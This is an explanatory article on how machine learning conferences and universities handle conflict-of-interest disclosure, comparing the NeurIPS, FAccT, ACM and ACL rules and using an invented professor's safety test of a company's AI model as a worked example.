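# Conflict-of-interest disclosure in machine learning research: the rules at conferences and universities

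## Conflicts of interest and who is told about them

A researcher has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as money from a company, could distort their professional judgement, whether or not it does. Disclosure means telling a paper's readers, the researcher's university or the funder about the conflict. Medicine has had rules on this for decades, because doctors and medical researchers have long had financial ties to drug companies. Machine learning adopted them later. Its researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, has asked authors about their funding and financial ties only since 2020. Academics in the field rely on companies for data and computing power. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that more than a quarter of the language-processing papers they examined had at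 least one author from industry.

### What the term means

Bosten and Kleinberg take their definition from *Conflict of Interest in the Professions*, a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person has a conflict of interest when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgement. Interests include loyalties and emotions as well as payments, provided they tend to make the person's judgement less reliable than it would normally be. A doctor exercises judgement on behalf of patients, while a researcher, according to Bero and Grundy (2016) in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, does so on behalf of the scientific community and the public, who act on the results.

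Medicine mostly uses a definition from a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body that is now the National Academy of Medicine. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of that report, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In research, the primary interest is the integrity of the work. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. Within limits, these are acceptable unless they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

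The two definitions mostly cover the same cases, but the medical one ranks the interests in advance, and Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, doubt that this is always possible. They discuss an example from the ethicist Christopher Mayes, an Australian fertility company whose code of conduct gives physicians a primary responsibility to the company and its shareholders. Mayes thinks the idea of a conflict of interest stops making sense when nobody can say which interest comes first. Wiersma and colleagues answer that two obligations can conflict without being ranked. A scientist who works for an AI company and publishes a safety test of its model is in much the same position as those physicians. Davis and Stark's definition fits such a case better because it depends on who relies on the judgement, and readers of a published test rely on the scientist's judgement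 regardless of who pays for it.

### Why a conflict is not the same as bias

Under both definitions, a conflict of interest depends on the researcher's situation rather than their conduct, so it exists even if they completely resist the temptation. The Association for Information Systems (AIS, 2026), a scholarly society that examined how its field's journals handle conflicts, points out that a conflict need not have benefited or harmed anyone, since the same outcome might have occurred without it.

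Researchers often take offence at the suggestion that they have a conflict of interest. Wiersma and colleagues note that lawyers are more relaxed and treat a conflict as something to manage. Some researchers answer that money would never sway them, or that critics should judge the results, not the finances. The National Academies give practical reasons for looking at a researcher's financial situation anyway. The lead investigator of a clinical trial makes countless small decisions, many of them hidden, such as which patients are eligible, whether the drug caused a bad reaction, and which statistical analysis to run. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the motive behind each one, and a hearing that tried to would be slow and intrusive. Most readers cannot check the results either, and those who can may do so only after the harm has occurred. A safety test of an AI model involves similar choices,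 such as which prompts to try and how to score a borderline answer.

There is also evidence that small gifts can influence people without their noticing. A sensible form therefore asks researchers what ties they have, rather than leaving them to decide whether a tie affected them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes one such form, a completed reporting checklist with an item on competing interests. The item requires authors to list research funding, free computing or model access, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models, whether or not they think the work suffered. One author reported a job at the bank NatWest Group, which had no role in the research. Another reported the public grant that had paid for about $70 of model access.

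The AIS and the National Academies disagree about whether to distinguish actual conflicts from "perceived" ones. The AIS says an actual conflict exists in the mind of the conflicted person and a perceived one in the mind of an observer. The National Academies reject this distinction because, in their view, it implies that a conflict isn't real until someone gives in to it, and it invites accusations based only on an uninformed observer's suspicion. Their version is easier to turn into a rule, since a university can ask about payments and shareholdings but can't check what a researcher is thinking.

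Conflicts vary in severity. Undue influence becomes more likely as the sum of money grows, the relationship gets longer and closer, and the researcher can make more decisions that nobody checks. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the results affect, and how far the researcher must answer to independent reviewers.

### Financial and non-financial interests

Most rules concentrate on money. The National Academies defend this on the grounds that money is easier to count than ambition or friendship, and that companies exert their influence mainly through money, since they cannot hand out prestigious scientific prizes. They do not argue that money corrupts more than those other motives do.

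It matters who receives the money. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidelines for doctors, distinguishes a payment to an individual from a benefit to a department that the individual manages, according to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of its guidelines programme. The National Academies are similarly more concerned about a consulting fee that raises a researcher's own income than about a payment to the university, which spends it under its own oversight.

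The British institute also recognises personal interests that involve no money, such as a clear public statement of opinion on the matter under review. People disagree about whether these should count as conflicts of interest. In 2005 a Scottish judge, ruling against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco, held that the smoker's unpaid expert witnesses were more biased than the company's well-paid ones because they had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy think such reasoning lets companies escape responsibility. They propose that a true conflict of interest differs from a mere interest in several ways. A person can in principle get rid of it, as one can sell shares but cannot undo one's training. It pushes results in a predictable direction, and it can affect far more than one person's work, as when an industry sponsors a whole body of research. They also cite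 an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, which had removed some experts for "intellectual" conflicts. Every removal preceded a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had removed nobody for supporting a product.

Wiersma and colleagues disagree, arguing that reputation and status drive behaviour strongly, perhaps more strongly than money, and that the two kinds of interest are often tangled together. Some cases from AI research don't fit neatly into either view. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, declares no financial tie to any of the companies whose models the study tested, but discloses that its sole author was also one of its three human raters. This interest was not financial, but the author could have removed it by having someone else do the rating. A settled conviction that AI is dangerous, or that it is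 harmless, is harder to deal with. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for outside bodies to evaluate AI, treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a decision), but concedes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

Personal relationships are the one non-financial source of conflict that Bero and Grundy readily accept. Spouses who work in the same laboratory usually need special permission and may not supervise each other.

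### Author conflicts and reviewer conflicts

The pages that machine learning conferences publish under the title "Conflicts of Interest" mainly cover relationships between authors and reviewers. They usually give instructions for assigning reviewers rather than rules on company money. The page from NeurIPS (2020) is typical. It tells authors and reviewers to enter their employers and graduate institutions from the past three years, along with relatives, advisers and recent collaborators, so that the conference can keep a paper away from people with a reason to favour or sink it. UAI's *Conflicts of Interest* (2026), from a conference on uncertainty in AI, defines a conflict as a personal interest in a paper's acceptance or rejection, held by someone who can affect that decision. ACL Rolling Review's *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest*, which applies to the main language-processing conferences,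 includes co-authors, students and supervisors from the past five years.

These declarations are not meant for readers of the eventual paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) even lets people hide a sensitive personal conflict from everyone except the organisers.

The 2026 handbook for the NeurIPS main track contains both sorts of rule (NeurIPS, 2026). The "Conflicts of Interest" section covers the information NeurIPS collects to assign reviewers. The "Funding Transparency Statement" section requires authors to disclose funding and competing interests to readers in the camera-ready paper, the final version they submit after acceptance. Funding means money, equipment or services that supported the paper itself. Competing interests are relationships outside the submitted work that others could see as influencing it.

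The two kinds of rule overlap a little. NeurIPS asks authors to list part-time consulting in the career history it uses to assign reviewers. That part of an author's profile is public, so a determined reader could find a consulting job there. The same instructions do not mention shares, gifts or grants.

The AIS classifies conflicts of interest by what they could distort. Some, such as a job offer or a payment, can affect how somebody conducts or reports research. Others affect how somebody evaluates it. The AIS's example is an editor who handles a paper by someone who is handling one of that editor's papers at the same time. From here on, "conflict of interest" means an author's conflict unless the text mentions reviewers.

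### Three audiences and four responses

Authors may have to disclose conflicts of interest to their readers, university and funder, and each can use the disclosure differently. Readers typically get a few lines in the paper, and they can do little more than discount the result or examine the methods more closely.

The university needs much more information. The National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, the next chapter of the 2009 report, calls for enough detail on the nature, length and dollar value of a relationship for officials to assess the risk. They can then change how the research proceeds. Much of this information can stay inside the university, because researchers and their families have a claim to privacy. However, universities also take company money, so they can have institutional conflicts of interest.

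The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, leaves most oversight to universities, while some private funders oversee their own policies directly. A funder's strongest power is its control over funding. In October 2008 the NIH suspended a $9 million grant for a study at Emory University after reports that the lead researcher had given the university seriously inaccurate information about outside income.

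The National Academies set out a sequence of steps for handling conflicts of interest, which reduces to four: disclose, review, manage and prohibit. Disclosure comes first because an institution cannot act on a tie it does not know about. An official or committee then reviews the tie against the researcher's duties and decides whether it amounts to a conflict and, if so, how serious it is. If safeguards would make the conflict tolerable, the institution writes a management plan, which sets conditions on the researcher. The plan might put a colleague without a conflict in charge of the project, or require the researcher to cut a shareholding to below a set value. If no safeguard would be enough, the institution prohibits the combination, and the researcher must either end the relationship or stay out of the research. Someone also has to check that the researcher has complied.

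Managing a conflict often means disclosing it to more people. Researchers who examined cases at the University of California found that its committees had judged 26 per cent of them to need management. The most common measure, used in 40 per cent of the managed cases, was to require disclosure in publications and talks. The National Academies' committee knew of no study of how well management strategies work, and it called disclosure essential but insufficient.

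*AI Security Priorities* (2026) was written by people with financial or institutional interests in its subject, so the research organisation RAND gave the full disclosure statement to independent reviewers and asked them whether the methods or recommendations favoured the conflicted parties. The reviewers had no financial interest in any organisation that the recommendations could affect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes prohibiting auditors from having a direct financial stake in the AI companies they assess. It acknowledges that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in those companies, so the rule would exclude many of the people best qualified to do the auditing unless they sold their shares.

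### The example of Professor A

Different rules require authors to disclose different things to different people, as an invented case illustrates. Professor A, who works at a university, and a student co-author publish a safety test of an AI model made by Company X, a publicly traded company. It is not known whether the ties described below influenced the test.

| Tie to Company X | Value | Who received or holds it |
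|---|---|---|
| Consulting fees in the past 12 months | $4,000 | Professor A |
| Shares in X | $3,000 | Professor A |
| Gift earmarked for A's research group | $100,000 | The university |
| Free access to X's models | $30,000 | The university |
| Internship at X two years ago | – | The student co-author |

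## The NeurIPS funding and competing-interests statement

NeurIPS introduced its disclosure rule when machine learning papers almost never mentioned conflicts of interest. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers published from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Only three contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, although roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the purely academic papers named a technology company in their acknowledgements. Both figures are rough because they come from keyword searches. An author who names Google may be thanking a colleague there for comments rather than the company for money, and a search for "conflict of interest" misses anyone who wrote "competing interests".

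### Two new requirements in 2020

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) introduced two new requirements. Authors had to discuss the potential broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. They also had to disclose funding and competing interests in the camera-ready version.

The organisers explained the impact statement and the funding disclosure only briefly. They wanted the impact statement "to provide a balanced perspective", and they wanted the disclosure because outside money could result in conflicts of interest. VentureBeat (2020), a technology news site, suggested that the disclosures might show how large a role big companies play in the field. Critics had already complained about the growing role of Google, OpenAI and Facebook at NeurIPS, but the organisers did not give this as their reason for the disclosure.

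The impact statement got most of the attention. Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that it would trivialise important issues and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors write their own impact statements. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, called the new rules a step in the right direction. None of the researchers VentureBeat quoted objected to declaring their funding.

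NeurIPS (2020) told authors to include the impact statement in the version for review and to add the funding disclosure only after acceptance, so reviewers saw the statement but not the disclosure. VentureBeat had reported that the impact statements would appear only in the final version, so either the plan changed or the report was wrong. Reviewers checked whether a paper addressed its impact adequately, but they could not reject it on that ground alone, and authors could write that the question did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

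The impact statement lasted one year in that form. The program chairs of NeurIPS (2021) replaced it with a paper checklist, a list of questions that authors answer about their own work. Authors no longer have to write a separate section on broader impacts, though one checklist question still covers them. The funding disclosure stayed outside the checklist and has changed little.

Some evidence suggests that a direct question on the checklist can increase disclosure, though it doesn't guarantee it. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that relied on crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks such as labelling data. In 2020, 4 of 34 such papers disclosed what the workers earned. In 2021, when the checklist included a question about pay, 26 of 48 did. The checklist also included a question about approval by an ethics board, but disclosure of this hardly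 changed, from 18 to 19 per cent. The samples are small, and nearly half of the 2021 papers still gave no information on pay.

### What authors must declare now

The current NeurIPS *Funding Transparency Statement* has two questions. The first is whether any author received outside funding or support for the work during the 36 months before submission. Support includes money, staff, data labelling, computing hardware, cloud services and programming help. Authors must list every source, whether a government agency, charity or company.

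The second question, on competing interests, covers the authors' other financial relationships from the same look-back period. The examples include sabbaticals and part-time jobs at companies, lecture fees, a paid seat on a start-up's advisory board, travel support and donated hardware. Unlike the NIH regulation, NeurIPS sets no minimum dollar amount, so a researcher who accepted $200 for a talk at a company has to declare it if the company is "broadly relevant" to the paper.

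NeurIPS does not define "broadly relevant" or give an example, so authors must decide for themselves which ties are relevant. It probably took the phrase from medicine, since a disclosure form posted by Ugeskriftet (2020), a Danish medical journal, uses the same words and the same 36-month period. In the form's example, an author who tests one type of lung cancer drug should report ties to organisations working on cancer treatment or diagnosis in general, not only those interested in that type of drug. By the same logic, someone who tests Company X's model should also declare consulting for X's competitors.

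The medical form also covers revenue paid to an author's institution on the author's behalf. NeurIPS asks only for "sources of revenue paid or promised to be paid", without saying to whom. This gap matters for professors because companies often give money to a university for a particular professor's group.

The look-back period ends at submission, although authors don't write the statement until months later. In 2020, they submitted papers in early June and final versions in late October. Read literally, the rule did not cover a consulting contract that an author first discussed and signed in August.

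NeurIPS has revised the wording since 2020, as a comparison with the original version of NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* shows.

| Subject | 2020 wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Disclose funding that could create a conflict | Disclose all funding and competing interests that could create one |
| Support for the paper | Includes "personal funding", data collection and data evaluation | Includes "personnel", and adds data processing and labelling |
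| Ties outside the paper | "interactions with any entity" | "financial relationships with any entity" |
| Author's main employer | No exemption | Exempt if the author lists it as their primary affiliation |
| Look-back period | 36 months | 36 months |
| Minimum amount | None | None |

Most of these changes tidy up the text. For example, "personal funding" looks like a slip for "personnel funding". The 2020 question was already about financial relationships, but replacing "interactions" with "financial relationships" makes it clearer that authors need not declare an unpaid collaboration with a company. The exemption for employers has the largest practical effect.

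### Why reviewers do not see the statement

NeurIPS uses double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. Disclosing a scholarship from a particular company could identify an author. NeurIPS (2026) therefore tells authors in its paper template to leave the disclosure out of the anonymous submission, and provides a command that hides it automatically.

Anonymity is a good reason to keep the statement out of the submitted manuscript, but it means reviewers don't know when a company is involved. They are the people best placed to ask whether the company chose the tests or saw the results early. The authors add the statement only after NeurIPS has accepted the paper.

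NeurIPS could collect the information earlier. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes how PLOS ONE, a scientific journal, requires a financial disclosure with each submission but keeps it separate from the manuscript. NeurIPS already collects authors' employment histories outside the paper, so it could collect financial disclosures in a similar way. In 2020 its program chairs could see authors' names during most of the review process, so they could have read the disclosures without revealing anything to reviewers. Authors would have more work, because they would have to declare their ties even for papers that NeurIPS rejected. The chairs would also need a policy for handling worrying disclosures.

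NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint, a public draft, before or during review, but its disclosure rule applies only to the final version. People who read about a safety test in a preprint may have to wait months to learn who funded it. If NeurIPS rejects the paper, its rule never requires the authors to disclose the funding.

### Employees and shareholders

An author who lists a company as their primary affiliation does not have to declare it as a competing interest. This seems reasonable for the job itself, since the company's name already appears under the title. The first question may not cover the employer either, because it is about "third-party" funding, and a company that pays its own staff to write a paper is arguably not a third party. If employees of Company X tested X's model using only X's money and computers, they could have nothing to declare. An empty statement would not mean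 that the authors were independent, so readers would have to check the affiliations.

The exemption also means that readers cannot tell from an affiliation whether an author has a large holding in the employer or none. Many employees of technology companies own shares or options in their employer, and these can be worth much more than a year's salary.

The rule is more useful when an author has two jobs. Hagendorff and Meding note that their search could not detect researchers who worked for both a university and a company but gave only one affiliation. Under the NeurIPS rule, a professor who lists the university and also works part-time for a company has to declare the company.

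The rule is unclear about shares for academics too. NeurIPS asks authors to list "sources of revenue", and a share that pays no dividend brings in no revenue until its owner sells it. On that reading, a professor could leave out a large shareholding. But the question is about "financial relationships", which surely include owning part of a company. NeurIPS also uses "revenues" loosely, since its sample statement lists donated hardware under that heading. The broader reading is therefore better, but NeurIPS could remove the doubt by mentioning shares explicitly. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors names stock ownership and options in its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*.

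Even a complete statement can give little detail. The sample statement lists the type of tie and the organisation, but not the amounts, the dates or which author has which tie. NeurIPS also does not ask what part the funder played in the research.

### Who checks the statements

The 2026 NeurIPS handbook and the template both require the disclosure. Neither names anyone who checks whether the statement is present or accurate, and neither sets a penalty for omitting it.

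NeurIPS is stricter about other paperwork. Authors who fail to update the profiles it uses to assign reviewers risk rejection. In the instructions printed with its checklist, NeurIPS (2026) also warns that it will reject any paper submitted without one. Reviewers take the checklist answers into account, and NeurIPS publishes the final answers with the paper. None of the 16 questions is about funding or competing interests. One is about the computing resources the experiments needed, including the type of hardware and the running time, but not about who paid for them.

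The organisers can punish violations of the NeurIPS Code of Ethics with sanctions as severe as revoking a paper's publication status, and they reserve the right to investigate after publication. But the code, as the handbook sets it out, covers matters such as the treatment of research participants, data and harm to society, and has no item on authors' finances. It refers to a separate policy for academic integrity. A deliberate lie about funding might well breach that policy, but forgetting to mention a lecture fee probably wouldn't.

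Nobody appears to have published a count of how many NeurIPS papers comply. The largest recent study of industry funding in the field, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), used funding information from 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Its database did not cover NeurIPS, so it used ICML instead. At the two machine learning conferences it included, 53 per cent of papers from 2018 to 2022 had no recorded funder. Presumably some of those papers had no outside funding, and others had funders that the authors failed to mention or the database missed.

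Anyone could count how many published NeurIPS papers contain a disclosure statement, since the papers are public. But NeurIPS gives no standard wording for authors with nothing to declare, so a missing statement could mean that the authors had no ties or that they forgot to include one. Checking whether the statements are true would require another record of the authors' income.

The crowdworker figures are a reason not to assume that compliance is high. Authors often failed to report pay even when a checklist that reviewers could read asked for it. The checklist doesn't ask for the funding statement, and authors add it after the decision on their paper. Still, researchers are used to thanking their funders, and many grants require it, so authors may disclose funding more reliably than competing interests.

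### Professor A's statement

Suppose that NeurIPS accepts Professor A's safety test of Company X's model. The authors now have to work through their ties to X.

Professor A's $4,000 in consulting fees belongs under competing interests. Professor A earned the money within the past 12 months, well inside the look-back period, and the small amount makes no difference.

It is unclear whether Professor A needs to disclose the $3,000 in shares. Professor A could leave them out under the wording "sources of revenue" but not under "financial relationships", so a cautious author would include them.

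NeurIPS expects authors to declare donations, and X earmarked its $100,000 gift for Professor A's own group. Professor A could argue that the gift is the university's relationship with X and not a personal one, because the money went to the university, but this argument is weak. If the gift paid for any part of the test, such as the student's time, it counts as funding. Otherwise it is a competing interest, and the statement below is written on that assumption.

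Free access to X's models, worth $30,000, counts as funding if the authors used it to run the test. NeurIPS asks about support for "any aspect" of the work, though it does not mention model access.

The student's internship also counts, since the questions cover every author and the internship took place two years ago. If the same student submitted another paper on X's models 18 months from now, the internship would fall outside the 36 months and the student could leave it out.

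If the authors follow the NeurIPS sample closely, they end up with something like this:

> Funding in direct support of this work: access to AI models donated by Company X.
>
> Additional revenues related to this work: Consulting for Company X; internship at Company X; donation to research group by Company X.

A cautious Professor A would add "shares in Company X" to the second line. Readers would then know about all five ties, but not that the gift was 25 times as large as the consulting fees, that the student was the one who had worked at X, or whether X had any say in how the authors tested its model.

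## FAccT's detailed disclosure and the venues that ask for less

In 2023, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT) asked authors whether companies that supported their research had any say in it, a question NeurIPS does not ask. FAccT covers the social effects of computer systems and welcomes audits of commercial products, so its authors may study companies that also fund them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, publishes the conference's papers.

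### How the rule began

In 2022 FAccT required authors to make a basic disclosure, which could be a single line naming whoever had directly supported the research, and strongly encouraged a detailed one. It made the detailed version compulsory in 2023. The organisers modelled the detailed version on existing practice at journals "in medicine and other fields".

In 2022 FAccT required authors to give basic funding information twice, first in a field on the submission form, where they entered "N/A" if they had no funding to report, and again in the camera-ready version. The organisers could therefore find out who had paid for a paper before they accepted it, while the manuscript stayed anonymous.

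Unlike NeurIPS, FAccT also provided a standard sentence for authors with nothing to declare. If all of them use it, a paper with no statement has left out a disclosure.

### The three elements

The detailed disclosure covers who supported the paper, what role each played, and which interests connect the authors to organisations the paper may affect.

Support includes money, data, materials and computing capacity. Authors give the grant number if there is one. They do not have to list their employers as supporters, because FAccT assumes that every institution listed as an affiliation has supported the work.

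Authors must also disclose other interests from the 36 months before submission, as at NeurIPS, and again there is no minimum amount. The list includes grants, jobs, patents, royalties, fees, travel support, donated equipment and seats on boards or committees. It does not mention shares, but ends with a broad category for any other interest, financial or not, that would lead a reasonable person to think the paper could affect the organisation involved or had been influenced by it. Shares in the company under study clearly belong there. An unpaid seat on a company's advisory board must also be disclosed, though probably not at NeurIPS, which asks about financial relationships.

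FAccT considers a relationship with an organisation relevant if publication may affect that organisation. This test is a little easier to apply than the NeurIPS phrase "broadly relevant". If a safety test makes Company X's model look bad, X's competitors may benefit, so an author who consults for one of them should declare that work. FAccT concedes that it cannot fully define "affected" and advises authors to list a relationship when in doubt.

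### What the role questions bring out

The second element is the unusual one. For each employer, funder or sponsor, authors must describe its role in at least five aspects of the paper:

- designing and conducting the study
- providing or collecting the data
- analysing and interpreting the data
- preparing, reviewing or approving the manuscript
- deciding to submit it

A company could influence a safety test of its own model at any of these points. It could steer the authors away from the prompts most likely to embarrass it, or give them a version of the model with stronger safeguards than the public one. It could argue that a borderline answer was harmless, ask for a softer abstract, or hold the paper back. Authors must also state where a funder had no role, so they could hide its involvement only by writing something false.

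One of FAccT's sample statements discloses a company's role that a list of funders would miss. An author works for a fictional company, NewCo, whose legal department helped review and approve the manuscript and took part in the decision to submit it. The paper had no outside funding, and the authors had no other interests to declare. A list of funders would therefore be empty, and readers would see NewCo among the affiliations without knowing about its lawyers' involvement. FAccT requires authors to describe an employer's role whenever anyone other than the listed authors was involved, whereas at NeurIPS the same authors might have nothing to declare.

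FAccT does not ask what the lawyers changed, so authors could write the same disclosure after a routine check for trade secrets as after a demand to delete a finding. They may add details but do not have to. The question about submission has a larger gap, because no disclosure is published when a company stops a paper.

The format is also easy to get wrong. In one of FAccT's samples, the authors state that NewCo took part in preparing and reviewing the manuscript, and later that it had no role in either. In another, they state that NewCo did not prepare or review the manuscript but do not mention approval, so readers cannot tell whether the company had to approve it. The organisers made these mistakes in their own examples, so authors rushing to meet a deadline probably would too. A form with a separate box for each activity would prevent most of them.

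### Disclosures by FAccT's own committee

FAccT's executive committee members applied the 36-month rule to themselves. FAccT (2022) published their statements, some of which also include later information. All the members stated that no employer or funder had instructed them on committee decisions.

The statements show how complicated a researcher's ties can be. Berk Ustun, of the University of California, San Diego, reported a year as a visiting scholar at Google and a grant from the National Science Foundation, the main US public funder of computer science. Part of that grant was an unrestricted gift from Amazon through a joint programme on fairness in AI, so naming only the foundation would have left Amazon out. Maria De-Arteaga, of the University of Texas at Austin, listed an unrestricted gift from Google and a 25 per cent stake in an inactive journalism company in Colombia. Aziz Huq,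 a law professor at the University of Chicago, had no corporate or government funding to report.

The statements are more detailed than the NeurIPS sample, but they do not give the size of any grant or gift. FAccT did not ask authors for amounts.

### Professor A's statement under the 2023 rule

Suppose FAccT had accepted Professor A's safety test in 2023. Free access to X's models would count as support. The consulting fees, the shares and the student's internship would count as financial interests. So would the $100,000 gift, assuming, as before, that it did not pay for any part of the test.

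The authors must also describe X's role. For this example only, suppose that X's lawyers read the draft and commented on it, but that the authors were free to ignore them. The statement might then read:

> Funding/Support: Company X gave the authors free access to the AI models they tested. X's legal department reviewed the manuscript but had no power to approve or reject it. X played no part in the study's design or conduct, the analysis, the writing or the decision to submit. Professor A has been a paid consultant for X since last year, owns shares in X, and leads a research group that received a donation from X. The student author was an intern at X two years ago. The authors declare no other financial interests.

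Readers now learn about the lawyers, and that it was the student who worked at X. Unlike the NeurIPS sample, FAccT's samples name the person who has each tie and give dates for past consulting. Readers still don't learn that the gift was far larger than the consulting fees.

### What FAccT asks for now

The detailed disclosure is missing from FAccT's current instructions. The guide for the 2026 conference (FAccT, 2026) lists acknowledgements and competing interests among the closing sections that authors "may include" if they apply. The competing-interests section is for authors' general sources of funding, second affiliations and other outside interests. It has no look-back period and no questions about what a funder did. FAccT's instructions for preparing final versions list the same sections, with no separate step for funding. FAccT (2026) updated the guide for the 2027 conference in August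 and left these sections optional.

The change happened some time after the 2023 conference. In the 2024 call for papers, FAccT encouraged authors to write about ethics, possible harms and their own backgrounds, but did not mention funding. By April 2025, FAccT (2025) was listing competing interests as an optional section. None of these documents explains the change or refers to the 2023 rule. The organisers may have dropped the rule deliberately or left it out by accident when they rewrote the instructions.

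FAccT requires one closing statement, in which authors say whether they used generative AI to prepare the manuscript and, if so, which tool and for what. They must include it even if they used none, and FAccT can reject a paper without review if its authors fail to disclose such use. Authors also tick a box on the submission form to confirm that they have included the statement, according to FAccT (2025). They must disclose even the use of ChatGPT to correct grammar, but the guide does not require them to disclose that a company such as OpenAI funded the study.

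### ACM's policy still applies

FAccT authors must follow ACM's conflict-of-interest policy as well as FAccT's own guide. The policy (ACM, 2019) covers everything ACM publishes after formal review. Authors should note any support that others might see as influencing their work. If their funding or employment creates a conflict, they should say so in the paper, for instance in a footnote on the first page. ACM gives the example of an author who has received research funding from the company whose product the paper describes, which is nearly Professor A's position.

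According to ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the corresponding author collects declarations of potential conflicts from all the co-authors. If Professor A is the corresponding author, he or she is responsible for asking the student about ties to X.

The penalties are clearer than those at NeurIPS. If a program chair finds during review that the authors have left out a real conflict, the chair can reject the paper or require them to disclose the conflict. After publication, ACM can retract the paper or replace it with a notice that explains why. Knowingly hiding a conflict violates ACM's code of ethics.

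However, the policy doesn't list which ties authors must declare or set a look-back period for their funding. Authors must decide whether a payment might look like an influence, though they are poorly suited to judge this. ACM also wants reviewers to see the declaration and take extra care with papers that have a conflict of interest. But FAccT tells authors to leave competing interests out of the anonymous submission, so its reviewers don't know which papers need that care.

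Professor A would therefore be unwise to treat the FAccT section as optional. It is less clear whether the student needs to disclose the internship, which ended two years ago, because ACM does not say how long a past job matters.

### The ACL conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing, where many papers on language models appear. Bosten and Kleinberg measured how often these papers' authors work for companies. They downloaded the papers that ACL venues had published since 2000 and sorted the authors' affiliations using lists of company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "Corp". They had 58,687 papers after removing damaged files and papers with missing affiliations.

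Of these, 27.65 per cent had at least one author from industry. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36 per cent in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35 per cent at EMNLP, one of the largest conferences, and 18 per cent at workshops. Only 2.68 per cent of all papers had authors solely from industry, so about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had an author from outside industry.

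Bosten and Kleinberg count each of these papers as having a conflict of interest, since a researcher with a company affiliation has one by definition. They call their measure literal and strict, and accept that others are possible. It counts only ties that appear in an affiliation, which readers can already see under the title. Professor A's paper would count as purely academic despite five ties to Company X. Nobody knows how many of the other 72 per cent of papers have hidden conflicts.

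The ACL did not require a conflict-of-interest statement from authors when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote. They called this ironic because the same people have to make one in academic journals, and they proposed a short statement or a checkbox at submission.

The ACL now requires disclosure, but not to readers. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), which the ACL last approved in September 2025, requires authors, reviewers and editors to disclose relevant affiliations and relationships "confidentially" at submission. It relies on the ACL's conference policy, updated in July 2026, to define a conflict. That policy is about who may review a paper, so it covers the paper's own authors, their recent associates, and anything else that could bias someone "in evaluating the paper". Under this definition, all authors have a conflict with their own paper, whether or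 not they own shares in the company they are studying.

Cahill and colleagues allow authors to include statements about funding in the acknowledgements, but do not require them to mention their funders. They ask authors who thank someone for a technical or material contribution to explain briefly why it was essential. Professor A could describe the free model access there. The policy does require authors to disclose any text or ideas that came from generative AI.

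From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which organises the reviewing, requires all authors to have a profile with an accurate employment history and rejects papers that break this rule. A recent internship at X should therefore appear in the student's profile. The rule is meant to tell authors apart and prevent fraud, and a job history does not show fees, gifts or shares.

The table sets these rules beside the current NeurIPS rule.

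| Rule | Funding of the paper | Authors' other ties | Company's role in the paper | Look-back period for financial ties | Who sees the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, current | Required | Required | Not asked | 36 months | Readers |
| FAccT, 2022 minimum | Required | Optional | Optional | None | Organisers, then readers |
| FAccT, 2023 | Required | Required | Required | 36 months | Readers |
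| FAccT, current | Optional | Optional | Not asked | None | Readers |
| ACM policy, which also covers FAccT | Expected if it might seem to influence the paper | Expected if they create a conflict | Not asked | None | Reviewers and readers |
| ACL, current | Allowed in acknowledgements | Required if they count as conflicts | Not asked | None | Confidential |

### Counting funders from acknowledgements

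Funding acknowledgements are another way to measure company involvement. Gnewuch and colleagues studied 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences using Scopus, a publication database that takes funders' names mainly from the acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded 10 per cent of the papers, public or non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent, and the remaining 39 per cent had no recorded funder. The company share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

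Gnewuch and colleagues treat the recorded funding as a lower bound, because authors may omit funders and the database may be incomplete. Authors employed by a company have little reason to mention their salary in the acknowledgements, and consulting fees and shares do not normally appear there either.

The method also misses some small companies. The researchers checked by hand every funder with more than ten papers and classed it as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. They then searched the rarer funders for names that matched companies already on their list, so a start-up that had funded three papers would usually go uncounted. But they call the industry category "Big Tech" and define it more broadly than that term suggests, so some of the 10 per cent may come from companies that most people would not call technology giants.

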